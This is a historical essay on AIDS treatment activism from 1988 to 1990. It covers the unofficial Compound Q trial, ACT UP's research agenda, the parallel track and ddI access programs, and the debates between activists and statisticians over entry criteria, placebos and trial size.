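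Alan Levin, an immunologist, started with three of his own patients, who had advanced AIDS. They were to receive three infusions over three weeks. Within twelve hours one man's white blood cell count had risen by about 35 percent, and by the seventh day Levin reported that every patient's count had at least doubled. He thought he would know within two months whether the drug worked. If it did, he said, every HIV-positive person in the country should have it by the end of the year.

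On the eighth day, after a second infusion, Tandy Belew, one of the three men, became confused and struggled to find words. Another, Norman Watkins, had a fever of 103 degrees. Levin wanted to cancel the second infusion for the next group. Delaney was inclined to go ahead, perhaps with a different dose, and let the patients decide. He told Levin that nothing in the blood work suggested harm. Levin answered, "I just see the evidence of harm walking through the door."

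Levin was right to trust what he saw, and the blood counts that had so pleased him were a poor guide. *A phase I/II study of trichosanthin treatment of HIV disease* (Price, Starrett and colleagues, 1990), which Levin and Delaney coauthored, reported the results and listed a mild rise in white blood cells among the side effects.

The study continued with healthier patients. By late June, doctors in four cities had treated forty-two people. Two had fallen into comas, and one of them died of the aftereffects. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Reportedly Aware of AIDS Drug Test*, another participant had killed himself. The FDA opened an investigation and wrote to Delaney that the study was illegal and should stop. The agency ended the letter by saying it looked forward to working with him, and it eventually let the study proceed.

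Volberding said that it "doesn't take a genius to hand out drugs", but that asking questions rigorously took discipline. Fauci called the study "a serious mistake" in the Los Angeles Times' *AIDS Underground*. He trusted Delaney's motives but worried that the next person to try it might be a fraud. Abrams, who had spent years persuading officials that community doctors could do research, feared that "self-educated medical scientists" like Delaney would shake people's confidence in their physicians.

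Delaney presented his findings at the 1990 international AIDS conference in San Francisco. He admitted that he had "stretched the rules" by including people who were taking other medicines, but said this made his study a "real-world laboratory". Arnold Relman, who edited the *New England Journal of Medicine*, was on the same panel and urged the audience not to go back to "the days of black magic".

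Some trial experts also favored "pragmatic" trials that mirrored ordinary care. Letting participants take other drugs doesn't necessarily ruin a randomized trial, because both groups will take roughly the same mix. But Delaney's Compound Q trial had no comparison group, so if a patient improved, nobody could tell whether the cause was Compound Q, another drug or luck.

The design was better suited to measuring side effects, since early safety trials often have no placebo group. The published report covers fifty-one patients. Price and colleagues put the highest tolerable dose at 30 micrograms per kilogram of body weight and recorded mental changes in six people. The official trial started at lower doses, but one of its eighteen patients also had a severe neurological reaction.

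The evidence of benefit was weak. Levels of p24, a protein from the virus, fell in ten of the eighteen patients who began with high levels, and CD4 counts rose in patients who had started above 50. But these changes appeared only in people who received all three infusions, and those people may have been the ones well enough to finish. The changes also appeared at every dose, and a higher dose made no clear difference. In the pentamidine trial, people on a higher dose got less pneumonia, which was the best evidence that the drug was responsible. In this trial, the lowest dose may already have been enough, or the drug may have done nothing useful. The study followed patients for only two months, which was too short to show much about whether they would live longer.

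Compound Q would have done badly on the list of questions Project Inform had given its readers in 1987. Belew's story also shows the trouble with testimonials. He thought he was dying, stopped all his medicines, and within two days felt he was recovering. In December he went back on Compound Q and told Frontline that he thought it was working.

Compound Q did not get a proper comparison until 1993, when BioWorld, a biotechnology news service, reported on a trial that randomly assigned 148 patients to a purified form of Compound Q, AZT, or both. The amount of virus in the blood fell fivefold in two patients, both on Compound Q alone. The drug did not significantly slow the disease, but the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit because there were so few cases of progression (five confirmed on AZT and one on Compound Q alone). Compound Q never became an approved AIDS drug.

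Volberding still thought Delaney should not have run the study without outside review, though he conceded to Frontline that researchers had to make sure they weren't slowing things down themselves. By early 1990 Delaney was planning another study of Compound Q, this time with official approval. He told a community forum that year that "it does take a lot longer to come up with answers" than he had thought.

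## How researchers began to listen, 1988–1990

Two weeks after ACT UP's protest at FDA headquarters in October 1988, a small group of its members met agency officials. David Barr, the lawyer in whose name the Treatment and Data Committee had requested records, recalled that the group picked about five issues to suit the people they were meeting instead of trying to work through forty demands. They agreed in advance which issues mattered most. Barr called the demonstration "theater" and thought the meeting went differently because by then the activists understood everything on their list.

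David France, who wrote a history of AIDS activism, gives the protests and the preparation equal credit in Michigan Public's *How To Demand A Medical Breakthrough*. He argues that the protests got activists into meetings, but that they would have achieved little there without workable proposals. On speed, at least, the activists also had unlikely allies in the administration and the drug companies, which already wanted faster approvals. That same autumn the FDA announced that it might approve drugs for life-threatening diseases without Phase 3 trials. *Unproven AIDS Therapies* (Levi, 1991) attributes this partly to pressure from patients and partly to a deregulation task force chaired by George Bush, then vice president.

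Early in 1989, activists testified to a federal committee that was reviewing how the FDA approved drugs for cancer and AIDS. The committee's chairman, Louis Lasagna of Tufts University, was an authority on clinical trials. He remembered a well-dressed woman with terminal breast cancer who spoke moderately about the need for new treatments, and about fifty AIDS activists who seemed "almost proud of looking bizarre" and dangled their watches to show that time was running out. But he said the New York group "must have read everything I ever wrote" and "quoted whatever served their purpose".

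They had certainly read some of it. ACT UP/New York's *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda* (1989) opens its section on failures in drug development with a passage by Lasagna, who had urged the FDA to make it a mission to get important new drugs to the public faster. Finding an expert who already half agreed with them and quoting him accurately probably helped the activists more than making their own argument would have. Harrington remembered euphoria and some wistfulness after the hearing. Once officials were dealing with them, he said, the activists would be "more responsible for some of the things that actually happened".

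Fauci first took the activists' side publicly over ganciclovir. Cytomegalovirus (CMV), a common virus, can infect the retina in people with AIDS and blind them, and ganciclovir appeared to prevent the blindness. When activists complained that the FDA was taking too long to approve the drug, Fauci helped them pressure the agency. Harrington (1993), in *The Crisis in Clinical AIDS Research*, cites ganciclovir as a drug good enough that nobody needed a randomized trial to see that it worked. That can be true when untreated patients get worse so predictably that any improvement is obvious, but it wasn't true of AZT, whose benefits took longer to show. Supporting ganciclovir was easy for Fauci because approval was the FDA's decision. The activists also wanted him to change NIAID's own trials, which was harder.

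### The Research Agenda

In June 1989 activists disrupted the opening ceremony of the international AIDS conference in Montreal. They also presented formal research posters, including "Drug Regulation Gone Wrong: The Saga of Ganciclovir", and handed out the fifteen-page Agenda. Staley (2014), in *25 Years Ago*, remembers that everyone at the conference's most exclusive reception was talking about it, and that he and Harrington felt they had earned a seat at the table, though he was hardly a neutral judge. Susan Ellenberg, NIAID's chief statistician for the ACTG trials, filled her copy of the Agenda with mostly dismayed notes but found enough sense in it to take it home to her colleagues.

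In the version that it revised that September, ACT UP set out twelve principles:

1. People with AIDS or HIV and their advocates should help design and run trials, with full votes on every committee that makes decisions.
2. The government should have a single strategy for testing all promising drugs, and stop waiting for individual researchers to propose studies.
3. Drugs for opportunistic infections should get as much priority as drugs against HIV.
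4. Trials should stop excluding women, children, poor and rural people, people of color, drug users, prisoners and people with hemophilia.
5. People who cannot tolerate AZT should be able to join trials of other drugs.
6. Researchers should update protocols as ordinary care improves.
7. Trials should allow drugs that prevent infections, avoid placebos and use endpoints well short of death.
8. Insurers should pay any medical costs of a trial that its sponsor doesn't cover.
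9. Companies should charge fair prices for drugs developed at public expense.
10. Community trial groups, the NIH and the FDA should get more staff and money.
11. Someone should keep an international registry of trials and promising treatments.
12. Promising treatments should be available to people whatever their income.

Much of this concerned problems that researchers had too. ACT UP/New York estimated that only about 7,000 Americans, less than half a percent of those with HIV, had ever joined an AIDS trial. It blamed bad design, inaccessible sites, placebos and the ban on preventive drugs. Even researchers who disliked the tone had some reason to keep reading if they couldn't fill their trials.

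The Agenda also contained mistakes. It described EPO and GM-CSF, two proteins that stimulate the production of blood cells, as enzymes, although this didn't affect its advice about who might need them. A more serious mistake was its proposal to use large non-randomized trials to test drugs that prevent opportunistic infections, on the grounds that new infections are easy to count. The main difficulty was making sure that the groups being compared were alike. ACT UP praised the community trials of pentamidine in the same document, but the San Francisco trial had been convincing because patients were randomly assigned to doses.

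ACT UP's judgment of drugs was better for those further along in development. It wanted six released immediately: ddI, ddC, EPO, GM-CSF, the antifungal fluconazole, and foscarnet, another treatment for CMV. All six later won FDA approval for some use. A second list, of treatments that ACT UP wanted tested faster, included hypericin, an herbal extract that had kept infected mice alive for more than 240 days, and peptide T, a short chain of amino acids meant to stop HIV from attaching to cells. Neither became an approved AIDS drug. But ACT UP was claiming less for these treatments, since it asked only for faster testing, and some treatments on any such list will fail.

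### Delaney's argument and the parallel track

Most researchers assumed they could run trials only if they controlled the supply of experimental drugs. Ellen Cooper, who headed the FDA's antiviral drug division, wrote in JAMA that early, widespread access "would slow or even halt the completion of controlled clinical trials". She sympathized with patients who wanted the drugs, but thought finishing the trials would help more people in the end. Fauci held the same view at first.

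Martin Delaney of Project Inform called it "morally offensive" to use access to treatment to force people into studies. In 1988 he made a different argument, one that appealed to researchers' own interests, to the Infectious Diseases Society of America, with Fauci present. Because trials were the only way to get a drug, he said, people who had no wish to be research subjects joined them. Some cheated or paid bribes to get in. They then took other treatments, mixed their pills with other participants' to reduce the risk of getting only placebo, and dropped out if they learned they were on it. If this continued, he warned, it would soon be impossible to do valid AIDS research in the United States. If patients could get the drugs elsewhere, he argued, the people who still volunteered would do so out of altruism or for the free, high-quality medical care, and they would be more likely to follow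 the rules.

Delaney's argument was ingenious, but he probably exaggerated the damage. In the first AZT trial, blood tests found the drug in few of the placebo patients. Paul Volberding, who led a later and larger AZT trial, called drug sharing there "an incredibly small problem". Delaney and Cooper were both guessing about whether enough people would volunteer once they had a choice. DelaneyTthought they would and Cooper disagreed, but neither had much evidence in 1988.

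Jim Eigo and other members of the Treatment and Data Committee had already worked out a practical proposal, which they presented to NIAID officials and researchers in April 1988. Once a drug entered Phase 2, people who were ineligible for the trial and had no reasonable alternative would be able to get it from their own doctors on a "parallel track". The FDA already had a program, the treatment IND, for giving unapproved drugs to desperately ill patients. *Expanding Access to Investigational Therapies for HIV Infection and AIDS* (Nichols, 1991) reports activists' complaint that this program required nearly as much evidence as full approval, and so helped people only at the very end of the process.

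Fauci changed his mind over a long series of conversations with ACT UP and Delaney. According to Levi, Fauci became convinced that a parallel track need not harm a trial if it served only people who couldn't join the trial. Officials in NIAID's trials program were also increasingly worried that patients weren't following protocols, which supported Delaney's argument.

These two reasons only partly fit together. Delaney wanted to stop forcing reluctant people into trials. But a parallel track that excludes anyone eligible for the trial does not help reluctant people who qualify, because they can still get the drug only by joining the trial. It does help people who might otherwise have lied about their medical history to get into the trial. So Fauci accepted Delaney's account of the problem but adopted a plan that addressed only part of it, and he found the plan acceptable because of the restriction.

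Fauci announced his support in a speech in San Francisco in late June 1989. He said he was as committed to controlled trials as ever, but he told the press that it was unnecessary "to hold a gun to their heads" to get people to join. He had not warned the FDA, which would have to approve any such program, or his boss, James Mason, the assistant secretary for health. Mason was reportedly angry, and some ACTG researchers said Fauci was undercutting good science. Fauci later recalled that "everybody here in Washington fell off their seats". But by July 19 Mason was describing a very similar plan to Congress, and the FDA's commissioner, Frank Young, insisted that he had been pushing the idea as hard as Fauci had.

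Fauci's own explanation was that the activists had been right. He told the *Washington Post* in 1989 that scientists and activists had begun with a mutual "blanket disgust", but "when the smoke cleared" the scientists realized that much of the criticism was "absolutely valid". Levi also mentions a suggestion that Fauci hoped to reduce the personal attacks on him. Larry Kramer had called him "an incompetent idiot" in print, then met him privately in Montreal to discuss the parallel track. We can't separate the two motives now. But if Fauci had only wanted the insults to stop, he could have conceded earlier instead of holding out for a condition that answered his scientific objection.

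In August, fifteen AIDS organizations agreed on a joint statement about how the parallel track should work. They wanted a drug to qualify as soon as researchers had found a tolerably safe dose and some early sign of benefit. Doctors would report side effects in every patient and, where possible, whether the drug was working. The organizations predicted that the program would complement the trials, because most people with HIV could never join one. By December, federal officials had drafted a formal policy with an added safeguard that, according to Nichols, required a trial to start enrolling before the parallel track opened or at the same time.

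### What happened to the ddI trials

By then the FDA had already released ddI, a drug related to AZT, without that safeguard. In late September 1989, after only Phase 1 trials, it let the manufacturer, Bristol-Myers, give ddI to patients through two programs, one for people who couldn't tolerate AZT and one for people who were getting worse despite taking it. Pink Sheet called the second program the first use of a mechanism like the parallel track. Three large trials were supposed to run alongside the programs, but they started several weeks late.

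The early numbers alarmed researchers. Los Angeles Times' *Lack of Volunteers May Hurt AIDS Drug Trials* (1989) reported that by early November about 1,000 people had signed up for ddI outside the trials and fewer than 100 had joined the trials, although many trial centers hadn't yet begun to recruit. The three trials needed more than 2,000 people. In March 1990 the AIDS researcher Lawrence Corey said that about 400 new patients were entering the access program each week and about 45 were entering the trials, according to Pink Sheet's *Bristol-Myers Dear Doctor Letter Will Warn of ddI-Associated Pancreatitis*. By June, Pink Sheet's *DDI Expanded Access Program May Be Affecting Enrollment* reported totals of over 9,000 in the access program and about 1,000 in the trials.

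Thomas Merigan, an ACTG researcher at Stanford, concluded that the program had probably delayed the approval of both ddI and ddC. He supported expanded access, but only once the trials were full. In Pink Sheet's *AIDS Clinical Study Enrollment Should Be Assured Before Expanded Access*, he reports that weekly enrollment in the ddI trials had fallen from between 40 and 60 people to 11, and that a ddC trial had only three of the 300 people it needed.

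Daniel Hoth, who ran NIAID's AIDS program, was not persuaded. He said that in their first six months the ddI trials had recruited at least as fast as any earlier AIDS trials. He thought recruitment might have dropped recently partly because more people were willing to take AZT, now that studies had shown a lower, less toxic dose to be equally effective. Bristol-Myers blamed bad publicity about side effects. Fauci said the release of ddI outside the trials was "not a parallel track" but "a head start," because patients had been able to get the drug for about eight weeks before the trials had any to give them.

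The trials' entry rules probably kept some volunteers out. One trial accepted only patients whose blood had lost more than 40 percent of its oxygen-carrying capacity because of AZT. One researcher told the Los Angeles Times that many doctors would stop AZT or order a transfusion before the loss became that severe. Their patients would then not qualify for the trial, and could get ddI more easily through the access program.

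A later trial suggests that access to a drug outside a trial need not prevent people from joining. In December 1990, NIAID opened a study of ddI and ddC for people who couldn't take AZT or no longer benefited from it. By the following September it had 467 participants, more than its target. The study may have been more attractive than the earlier trials because it offered two newer drugs. Two of the three earlier trials had compared ddI with AZT, so a participant might be assigned to the old drug.

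Cooper was right that early access could slow a trial, if Merigan's figures are a fair guide, but he was wrong to fear that it would stop one. The first of the ddI trials had produced results by April 1992, even though the FDA had approved the drug in the meantime. Fauci later overstated the opposite case when he said that expanded access "hasn't hampered anything". Enrollment figures can't show whether Delaney was right in his main claim, that volunteers with a choice would follow the rules better. Testing that would have required comparing how faithfully people took their pills before and after the change.

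The program also showed how little anyone could learn about a drug outside a trial. In March 1990 newspapers reported that people in the access program were dying at a much higher rate than people in the ddI trials, and a Harvard faculty member called this "an absolute disgrace". The FDA, the company and patients' advocates replied that the people in the program had been sicker to begin with. They were probably right, since the program was meant for patients who had run out of options. But because patients had not been randomly assigned to the two groups, comparing the death rates could not show whether ddI was to blame.

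### Uninvited at the ACTG

Fauci was much more open to activists than the researchers he funded. In 1989 he told Hoth to get the ACTG used to having activists at its meetings, and to explain that Eigo and Harrington were "good guys" who could follow the science. The researchers balked. One asked how they could seriously discuss a promising drug if somebody in the room thought peptide T was "the greatest thing since sliced bread". The question was fair, since ACT UP was asking for wider trials of peptide T that same year.

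In November, members of the Treatment and Data Committee went to an ACTG meeting uninvited. "We were not given a warm welcome," Harrington wrote. NIAID first offered them an advisory group, the Community Constituency Group. After another year of pressure, it gave the group's members seats on the ACTG's committees.

Some researchers had good reason to doubt what the activists knew. Douglas Richman, the San Diego researcher who had defended placebo trials, heard Harrington lecture on CMV at the new group's first meeting and said he would have punished a medical student for a talk that inaccurate. Richman later called Harrington "a very sophisticated, important contributor to the whole process". The two remarks suggest that Harrington was admitted to the discussion well before he had mastered the subject, and learned much of it there. Fauci said that some activists were "brilliant" and that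 others had "no idea what the hell they're talking about".

Brenda Lein, who had once struggled through a foot-high stack of papers, came to meetings with a Mohawk and seven earrings in one ear. She could see people deciding that she was a street activist who knew nothing. When she spoke and made sense, they usually answered her seriously, if reluctantly.

Donald Abrams, who had helped community doctors in San Francisco run their own trials, raised a different objection. He was gay, and he asked what right the activists had to speak for gay people when he was "just on the other side of the fence". The activists were often more radical than most gay men, and many people with HIV were not gay men. Moisés Agosto, an activist who had moved to New York from Puerto Rico, found that people in minority communities generally saw treatment activism as "an upper-middle class, white gay-boy thing to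 do". Michelle Roland of ACT UP/San Francisco later conceded that she had never represented people with AIDS, only activists.

Researchers had practical reasons to deal with the activists anyway. They needed patients to join trials and stay in them, and Fauci thought activists had "probably a better feel for what a workable trial was" than the investigators. But activists could also misjudge patients. In the Agenda, ACT UP declared that nobody with "even a vestigial instinct for self-preservation" would join a placebo trial. About 1,500 people with HIV but no symptoms had already joined Volberding's AZT trial, in which a third received a placebo.

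## What activists and statisticians agreed about trial design, 1989–1990

Susan Ellenberg, the NIAID statistician who took the Agenda home to her colleagues, was almost afraid to approach the men in muscle shirts and earrings who were handing it out in Montreal. She had moved to NIAID from the National Cancer Institute in 1988 because she thought infectious disease researchers had little experience of large trials. In the Cancer History Project's *Susan Ellenberg high school teacher to leading biostatistician*, she recalls that the clinicians around her expected activists to demand approval for drugs without any evidence. After reading the Agenda, she thought, "These people should be our partners, not our enemies," because she concluded that ACT UP wanted rigorous research done more efficiently.

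Back in Bethesda, Ellenberg invited statisticians from the NIH, Harvard and the FDA to discuss the Agenda. Two days before the meeting, someone from ACT UP phoned to say the group had heard about it and needed to be there, and two members came. David Byar, who headed a statistics branch at the National Cancer Institute, said nobody watching through a window would have believed these were statisticians, because they were so excited and disagreed so widely. The group met again two weeks later and then every three months, at the same time as the ACTG meetings, which were still closed to activists. About 20 people came to the first meeting of what became the Statistical Working Group. Attendance later reached 120 and included some of what Ellenberg calls "the braver clinicians".

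Byar, who died of AIDS in August 1991, did much of the teaching. He was impatient with fools, whether activists, researchers or statisticians, but he would explain the logic of a controlled trial until his listeners understood it.

Rebecca Smith of ACT UP/New York, who had worked on the booklet for people considering a trial, became close to several of the statisticians. Their meetings led to a report with nine authors, *Issues in the design of drug trials for AIDS* (Green, Ellenberg and colleagues, 1990), in which Smith is listed under the Community Research Initiative. She and her co-authors argued that the epidemic made valid scientific comparisons "more important, not less so".

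Ellenberg says the researchers adopted many of the activists' ideas, and that the activists listened when statisticians explained why others wouldn't work. She also resisted the Agenda's demand for votes on every committee, because she didn't want anyone from the community on the board that saw results while a trial was still running. She thought it was too much to ask people facing a fatal disease to keep quiet about a drug that looked promising. She explained this at a large meeting, unsure how people would react, and nobody objected.

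### Who could join a trial

Researchers traditionally defended strict entry criteria as a way to get a clear answer quickly. The National Academies' *Clinical Research and Drug Regulation* explains that they looked for participants who had no other serious disease and took no other medicines, so that only the drug could explain a change. They also enrolled only as many people as they needed to answer the question, because they thought it unethical to expose more patients than necessary to an unproven drug. Fauci says in *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership* that this rigid approach had worked very well for other diseases.

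Recruiting only people with a single disease worked badly for AIDS trials. People with damaged immune systems could get more than thirty secondary diseases, and most patients had at least three over their lifetimes. Some took ten or more medicines. Jim Eigo told the Society for Clinical Trials in 1990 that researchers were used to people "who are sick in a single way", and that looking for such people had wrecked their efforts to fill AIDS trials. At one New York site for the ddI trials, researchers had screened 150 people with AIDS and found 3 eligible. Eigo was speaking on a panel at Ellenberg's invitation, and Hoth, Finkelstein and colleagues published the discussion in *Studying treatments for AIDS* (1992).

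At that rate, a site has to screen fifty people for each one it enrolls. Other sites may have done better, but Mark Harrington similarly complained that another study was enrolling at a "snail's pace" because participants had to test positive for the viral protein p24. ACT UP/New York had already objected to this rule in the Agenda. Some people with AIDS had no detectable p24, and some people with p24 had no symptoms.

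Terry Sutton, an activist in San Francisco, was going blind from CMV. He could not join a trial of a drug for it because he had already tried another drug, which had failed. "The idea of clean data terrifies me," he said, because it punished people for treating their disease early. His roommate had decided to put off all treatment so that he would still qualify for a better trial later. "You only get to be a pure subject once," Sutton said. If many people did the same as his roommate, the entry criteria were harming patients who never joined a trial.

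Trial experts had been arguing about this since before AIDS activism began. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a professor at Yale's medical school, described two attitudes to clinical trials. People with a pragmatic view want a trial to help doctors decide how to treat the patients they actually see, so they accept the variety and ambiguity of ordinary practice. People with a fastidious view fear that this will produce a messy answer, so they prefer similar patients and tightly controlled conditions. The ethicist Robert Levine, also at Yale, repeated the distinction in a 1986 book on research ethics. From there it reached *AIDS Treatment News*, which gave activists an established scholar's name for what they wanted.

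Admitting a mixed group of patients to a randomized trial can make the comparison less precise, because a drug's effect is harder to see when patients' health varies a great deal for other reasons, but it does not bias the result. Paul Volberding called the choice between strict and broad entry criteria a trade-off, because strict criteria made a trial more efficient but its results might not apply to other patients.

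Byar went further at a symposium on trial methods that NIAID and the FDA held in Bethesda in November 1989, where he called the criteria for AIDS trials "far, far too restrictive", according to the Pink Sheet. He accepted excluding patients only to steer them toward the trial that suited them best or to protect them from a treatment that would harm them. He thought exclusions mattered more in early trials, where researchers could mistake a patient's abnormal blood results for a side effect. In later trials he wanted patients with abnormal results included, because doctors would give them the drug if it worked and needed to know whether they could tolerate it.

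Robert Temple, who ran one of the FDA's drug evaluation offices, told the same symposium that well-designed trials with few exclusions would make the parallel track unnecessary. He and Byar favored "low-tech" trials, which would admit many kinds of patients. Byar also wanted them to collect much less data on each patient. Such trials would have addressed activists' complaints about access while keeping the controlled comparison.

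The activists and statisticians had each concluded that entry criteria were too strict, but for different reasons. Ellenberg remembered the activists "screaming that people couldn't get into trials", while the statisticians worried that the results wouldn't apply to anybody. But the activists did change some experts' minds. Levine came to oppose standard exclusions based on abnormal laboratory results, and said the issue hadn't occurred to him until Harrington explained it.

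### What participants took during a trial

A man Smith knew believed AZT was holding back his AIDS-related dementia. He also wanted an experimental drug to protect his eyes from CMV, but his doctor told him he would have to stop taking AZT to join the drug's trial. Smith said the man was being asked to choose "between his vision and his sanity". With her support, he asked whether there was any medical reason not to take both drugs and whether anyone had studied them together. He eventually joined a new study that alternated the two drugs.

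To keep the data clean, researchers often excluded people who were taking other medicines. Byar thought this was usually unnecessary in a randomized trial, because both groups should be taking much the same mix of other medicines. There can still be good medical reasons to keep drugs apart. AZT damages the bone marrow, so adding a second drug that does the same could be dangerous.

He also saw no statistical barrier to participants joining two trials at once. A factorial design combines two trials into one by assigning each participant twice, once to the first drug or its placebo and once to the second drug or its placebo. A quarter of the participants get both drugs and a quarter get neither. Researchers can use everyone's results to judge each drug, as long as neither drug changes how well the other works.

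Bans on other treatments were also hard to enforce. Federal trials at first prohibited alternative therapies, but many participants secretly used them. Researchers gradually came to tolerate these therapies, partly because some patients refused to enter or stay in trials that banned them. Michelle Roland of ACT UP/San Francisco argued that all research on patients was muddy, and that unless researchers let participants be honest about what they were taking, "you don't even know how muddy it is."

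Secret use of the experimental drug itself does more damage, and an example shows how much. Suppose that 10 percent of people on placebo fall ill during a trial and 5 percent of people on the drug do. The researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference (statisticians call this 80 percent power), and they use the usual one-in-twenty standard for ruling out chance. A common formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

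n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the proportions who fall ill in the two groups, and 7.85 comes from using 80 percent power and the one-in-twenty standard. With proportions of 0.10 and 0.05, each group needs about 432 people.

Now suppose that a fifth of the placebo group secretly takes the drug and gets its full benefit. Their risk falls to 5 percent, which lowers the rate for the whole placebo group to 9 percent. The gap between the groups narrows from five percentage points to four. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, the trial now needs about 635 people per group, or roughly 400 more in total. If the researchers don't know about the cheating and stop at 432 per group, their chance of detecting the benefit drops from 80 percent to about 64 percent. They can't safely exclude the cheaters from the analysis either, because people who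 cheat may be sicker or more determined than the rest, so the remaining groups might no longer be alike.

ACT UP had argued in the Agenda that researchers often enlarged placebo trials to allow for participants who dropped out or took other drugs, and that the larger trials delayed results and exposed more people to risk. The arithmetic supports this argument, but how much larger a trial must be depends on how many participants cheat. A fifth may be too high an estimate, given how few placebo patients in the first AZT trial had the drug in their blood.

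Allowing preventive medicines also increases the number of people a trial needs. If everyone in the example takes a drug that halves their risk of falling ill, the rates drop to 5 percent on placebo and 2.5 percent on the experimental drug. With fewer illnesses to count, the trial needs about 903 people per group, which could be more than the secret pill-taking would require. Broader entry criteria would help by giving researchers more people to recruit.

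Researchers and activists also explained cheating differently. Many investigators saw it as a problem of managing difficult patients. Smith thought that people who broke the rules were "not buying in, on some level", and that their doctors had probably failed to explain the trial or had designed one that patients couldn't accept. Douglas Richman objected that researchers weren't "completely out to lunch". The nurses at his center spent all their time with patients and knew which protocols the patients disliked and why. But the nurses heard these complaints from people who had already joined, while activists also knew people who had considered a trial and decided not to join.

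### Women, minorities and drug users

In 1989 Robert Steinbrook, a reporter at the Los Angeles Times, used the Freedom of Information Act to find out who was in the ACTG's trials. Two years later, New York activists presented their own figures for women at the international AIDS conference.

| Group | Share of US AIDS cases | Share of ACTG participants |
|---|---|---|
| Black and Latino adults (1989) | 42% | 20% |
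| People who injected drugs (1989) | 28% | 11% |
| Women (1991) | 9.8% | 6.7% |

Activists argued that the official definition of AIDS missed many ill women, so the gap for women may have been wider than it looks.

Some of the causes were practical. Five of the thirteen cities with the most AIDS cases, including Houston, Philadelphia and Atlanta, had no ACTG site. Poorer people might not be able to afford travel or find child care. Many investigators also avoided drug users because they expected them to miss appointments, although other doctors said that people in drug treatment made good participants.

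Some rules meant to protect people also kept them out of trials. Until 1986, researchers routinely barred women of childbearing age because a drug might harm a fetus and lead to a lawsuit. The NIH then changed its rules, but many protocols still excluded women, and some women said researchers turned them away even after they offered to be sterilized. Many white gay men regarded a place in a trial as a benefit, but Black Americans who remembered the Tuskegee study had reason to see it differently. In that study, government doctors had withheld treatment from some 400 Black men with syphilis to see how the disease progressed. Changing the entry criteria would not be enough to bring people who remembered it into trials.

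Activists argued that broader trials would be fairer and would also produce better science, because a drug might work differently in different people. The fairness argument was easier to defend. Ellen Cooper of the FDA pointed out that patients differ in many ways, and that nobody had grounds to assume in advance that race and sex were the differences that mattered. Fauci later said that researchers could find out whether a drug acted against the virus by testing it on people who lived on Park Avenue, but would need a more varied group to learn how best to use it.

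Doctors also learn little about a group from a trial that admits only a few of its members. If women made up 6.7 percent of the 432 people in each arm of the example trial, there would be 29 women on the drug and 29 on placebo. Researchers would expect about three to fall ill on placebo and one or two on the drug, far too few to show whether the drug worked for women. To answer that question with the same confidence, they would need 432 women in each arm.

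A Veterans Administration study of AZT, reported in 1991, had enrolled too few Black and Latino patients to analyze either group separately, so the researchers combined them. The combined group seemed to respond to the drug differently from white patients, and a Washington Post headline warned that AZT might have "racial limits". Ron Johnson of New York's Minority Task Force on AIDS called the method sloppy. Activists who wanted more minority patients in trials had good reason to object, since the result came from having too few of them.

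In October 1989 NIAID announced $9 million in contracts for community programs in fourteen cities. Fauci said in the Los Angeles Times' *Minorities, Drug Users Targets of AIDS Research* that he hoped to include patients whom the big academic centers had missed. Agreement on the principle did not change enrollment quickly. The National Academies found that women were still fewer than 7 percent of ACTG participants at the end of 1991. *Minority patients ignored in HIV drug trials* describes a May 2002 study that found Black and Hispanic patients were still only about half as likely as white patients to take part in HIV trials.

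### Placebos

The activists changed their position most on placebos. ACT UP had called placebo trials in AIDS a form of Russian roulette, and that argument had drawn many people into the movement. But once the activists accepted that controlled trials should decide which drugs doctors used, they had to consider which kind of control would give an answer soonest. Byar told them that placebos were sometimes in patients' best interest, "whether they realize it or not".

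Comparing a new drug with an existing treatment, as ACT UP preferred, could require many more people than comparing it with a placebo. In the example, 432 people per group are enough to show that a drug cuts illness from 10 percent to 5 percent. If an existing treatment already keeps illness down to 5 percent and the new drug would reduce it to 4 percent, the trial needs about 6,700 per group. The difference in size doesn't justify withholding a treatment that works, but where none existed, a short placebo trial could give a clearer answer than a comparison of two unproven drugs.

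Another option was to compare people on the drug with the records of earlier patients, as Mathilde Krim had wanted for AZT. D. Bruce Burlington of the FDA said the agency often accepted such comparisons. However, the company had to show how the disease would have developed without the drug, and the course of AIDS kept changing as doctors diagnosed people earlier and treated infections better. Survivors in 1990 might seem to have benefited from a new drug when they had benefited from better care.

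Byar told the Bethesda symposium that an uncontrolled trial could be justified if there was no other treatment to compare with, many patients would die or become seriously ill without the drug, and the drug was not so toxic that its harm might easily outweigh its benefit. He also looked for enough experience of the untreated disease to make the result unambiguous, and a scientific case strong enough for people to believe a positive finding. Ganciclovir probably came close to this standard, but AZT did not.

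By 1991, Eigo was telling a panel that he had once seen no need for placebos but now thought they were useful when a short trial could quickly answer an important question. He had already argued at the Bethesda symposium that if every arm of a trial addressed a question that mattered to people with AIDS, enough of them would find every arm acceptable and enroll. Doctors had usually discussed equipoise as a matter of their own uncertainty, but Eigo's version also depended on whether patients were uncertain and wanted to know the answer. Harrington made a similar point at the symposium, saying that discussions of method usually overlooked who decides what question a trial should answer.

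Ellenberg also considered patients' interests before the statistical design, saying in the FDA's *Susan Ellenberg* that "you first have to decide what's best for the patients".

ACTG protocol 076 was designed to test whether AZT could stop pregnant women from passing HIV to their babies. The women would receive either AZT or a placebo. Women's advocates and some ACTG investigators protested that this plan put the fetus first and would deny some women a drug they needed. In September 1990 an FDA advisory committee recommended starting treatment earlier in pregnancy and excluding women with AIDS or severe immune damage so that they would get AZT. The trial kept its placebo group. Advocates still worried about giving AZT to healthier women, for whom it had no proven benefit and might carry a risk of cancer. In 1994 the trial found that AZT cut transmission by about two-thirds, a benefit made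 clear by comparison with the placebo group. The critics had still been right to ask which women could safely go without AZT for several months.

### The articles of November 1990

Two consecutive articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* of November 8, 1990, took up many of these ideas. *Design considerations for AIDS trials* (Byar, Schoenfeld and colleagues, 1990) gave a group of statisticians' reactions to ACT UP's Agenda. It had twenty authors, including Ellenberg. Byar and colleagues wanted broader entry criteria, partly because doctors would eventually offer the treatments to all kinds of patients, and they wanted participants who developed an infection to be able to join a second trial for it. They also considered running the three phases of testing at the same time, discussed factorial designs, and asked for patients and their organizations to help plan trials.

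Byar and colleagues disagreed with part of the Agenda. ACT UP had proposed testing preventive drugs in large non-randomized trials, but the statisticians held that randomized trials offered the best chance of judging AIDS drugs accurately. They even suggested extending randomization to Phase 1. They would randomize patients only when no treatment was obviously preferable for them, a limit that activists could accept.

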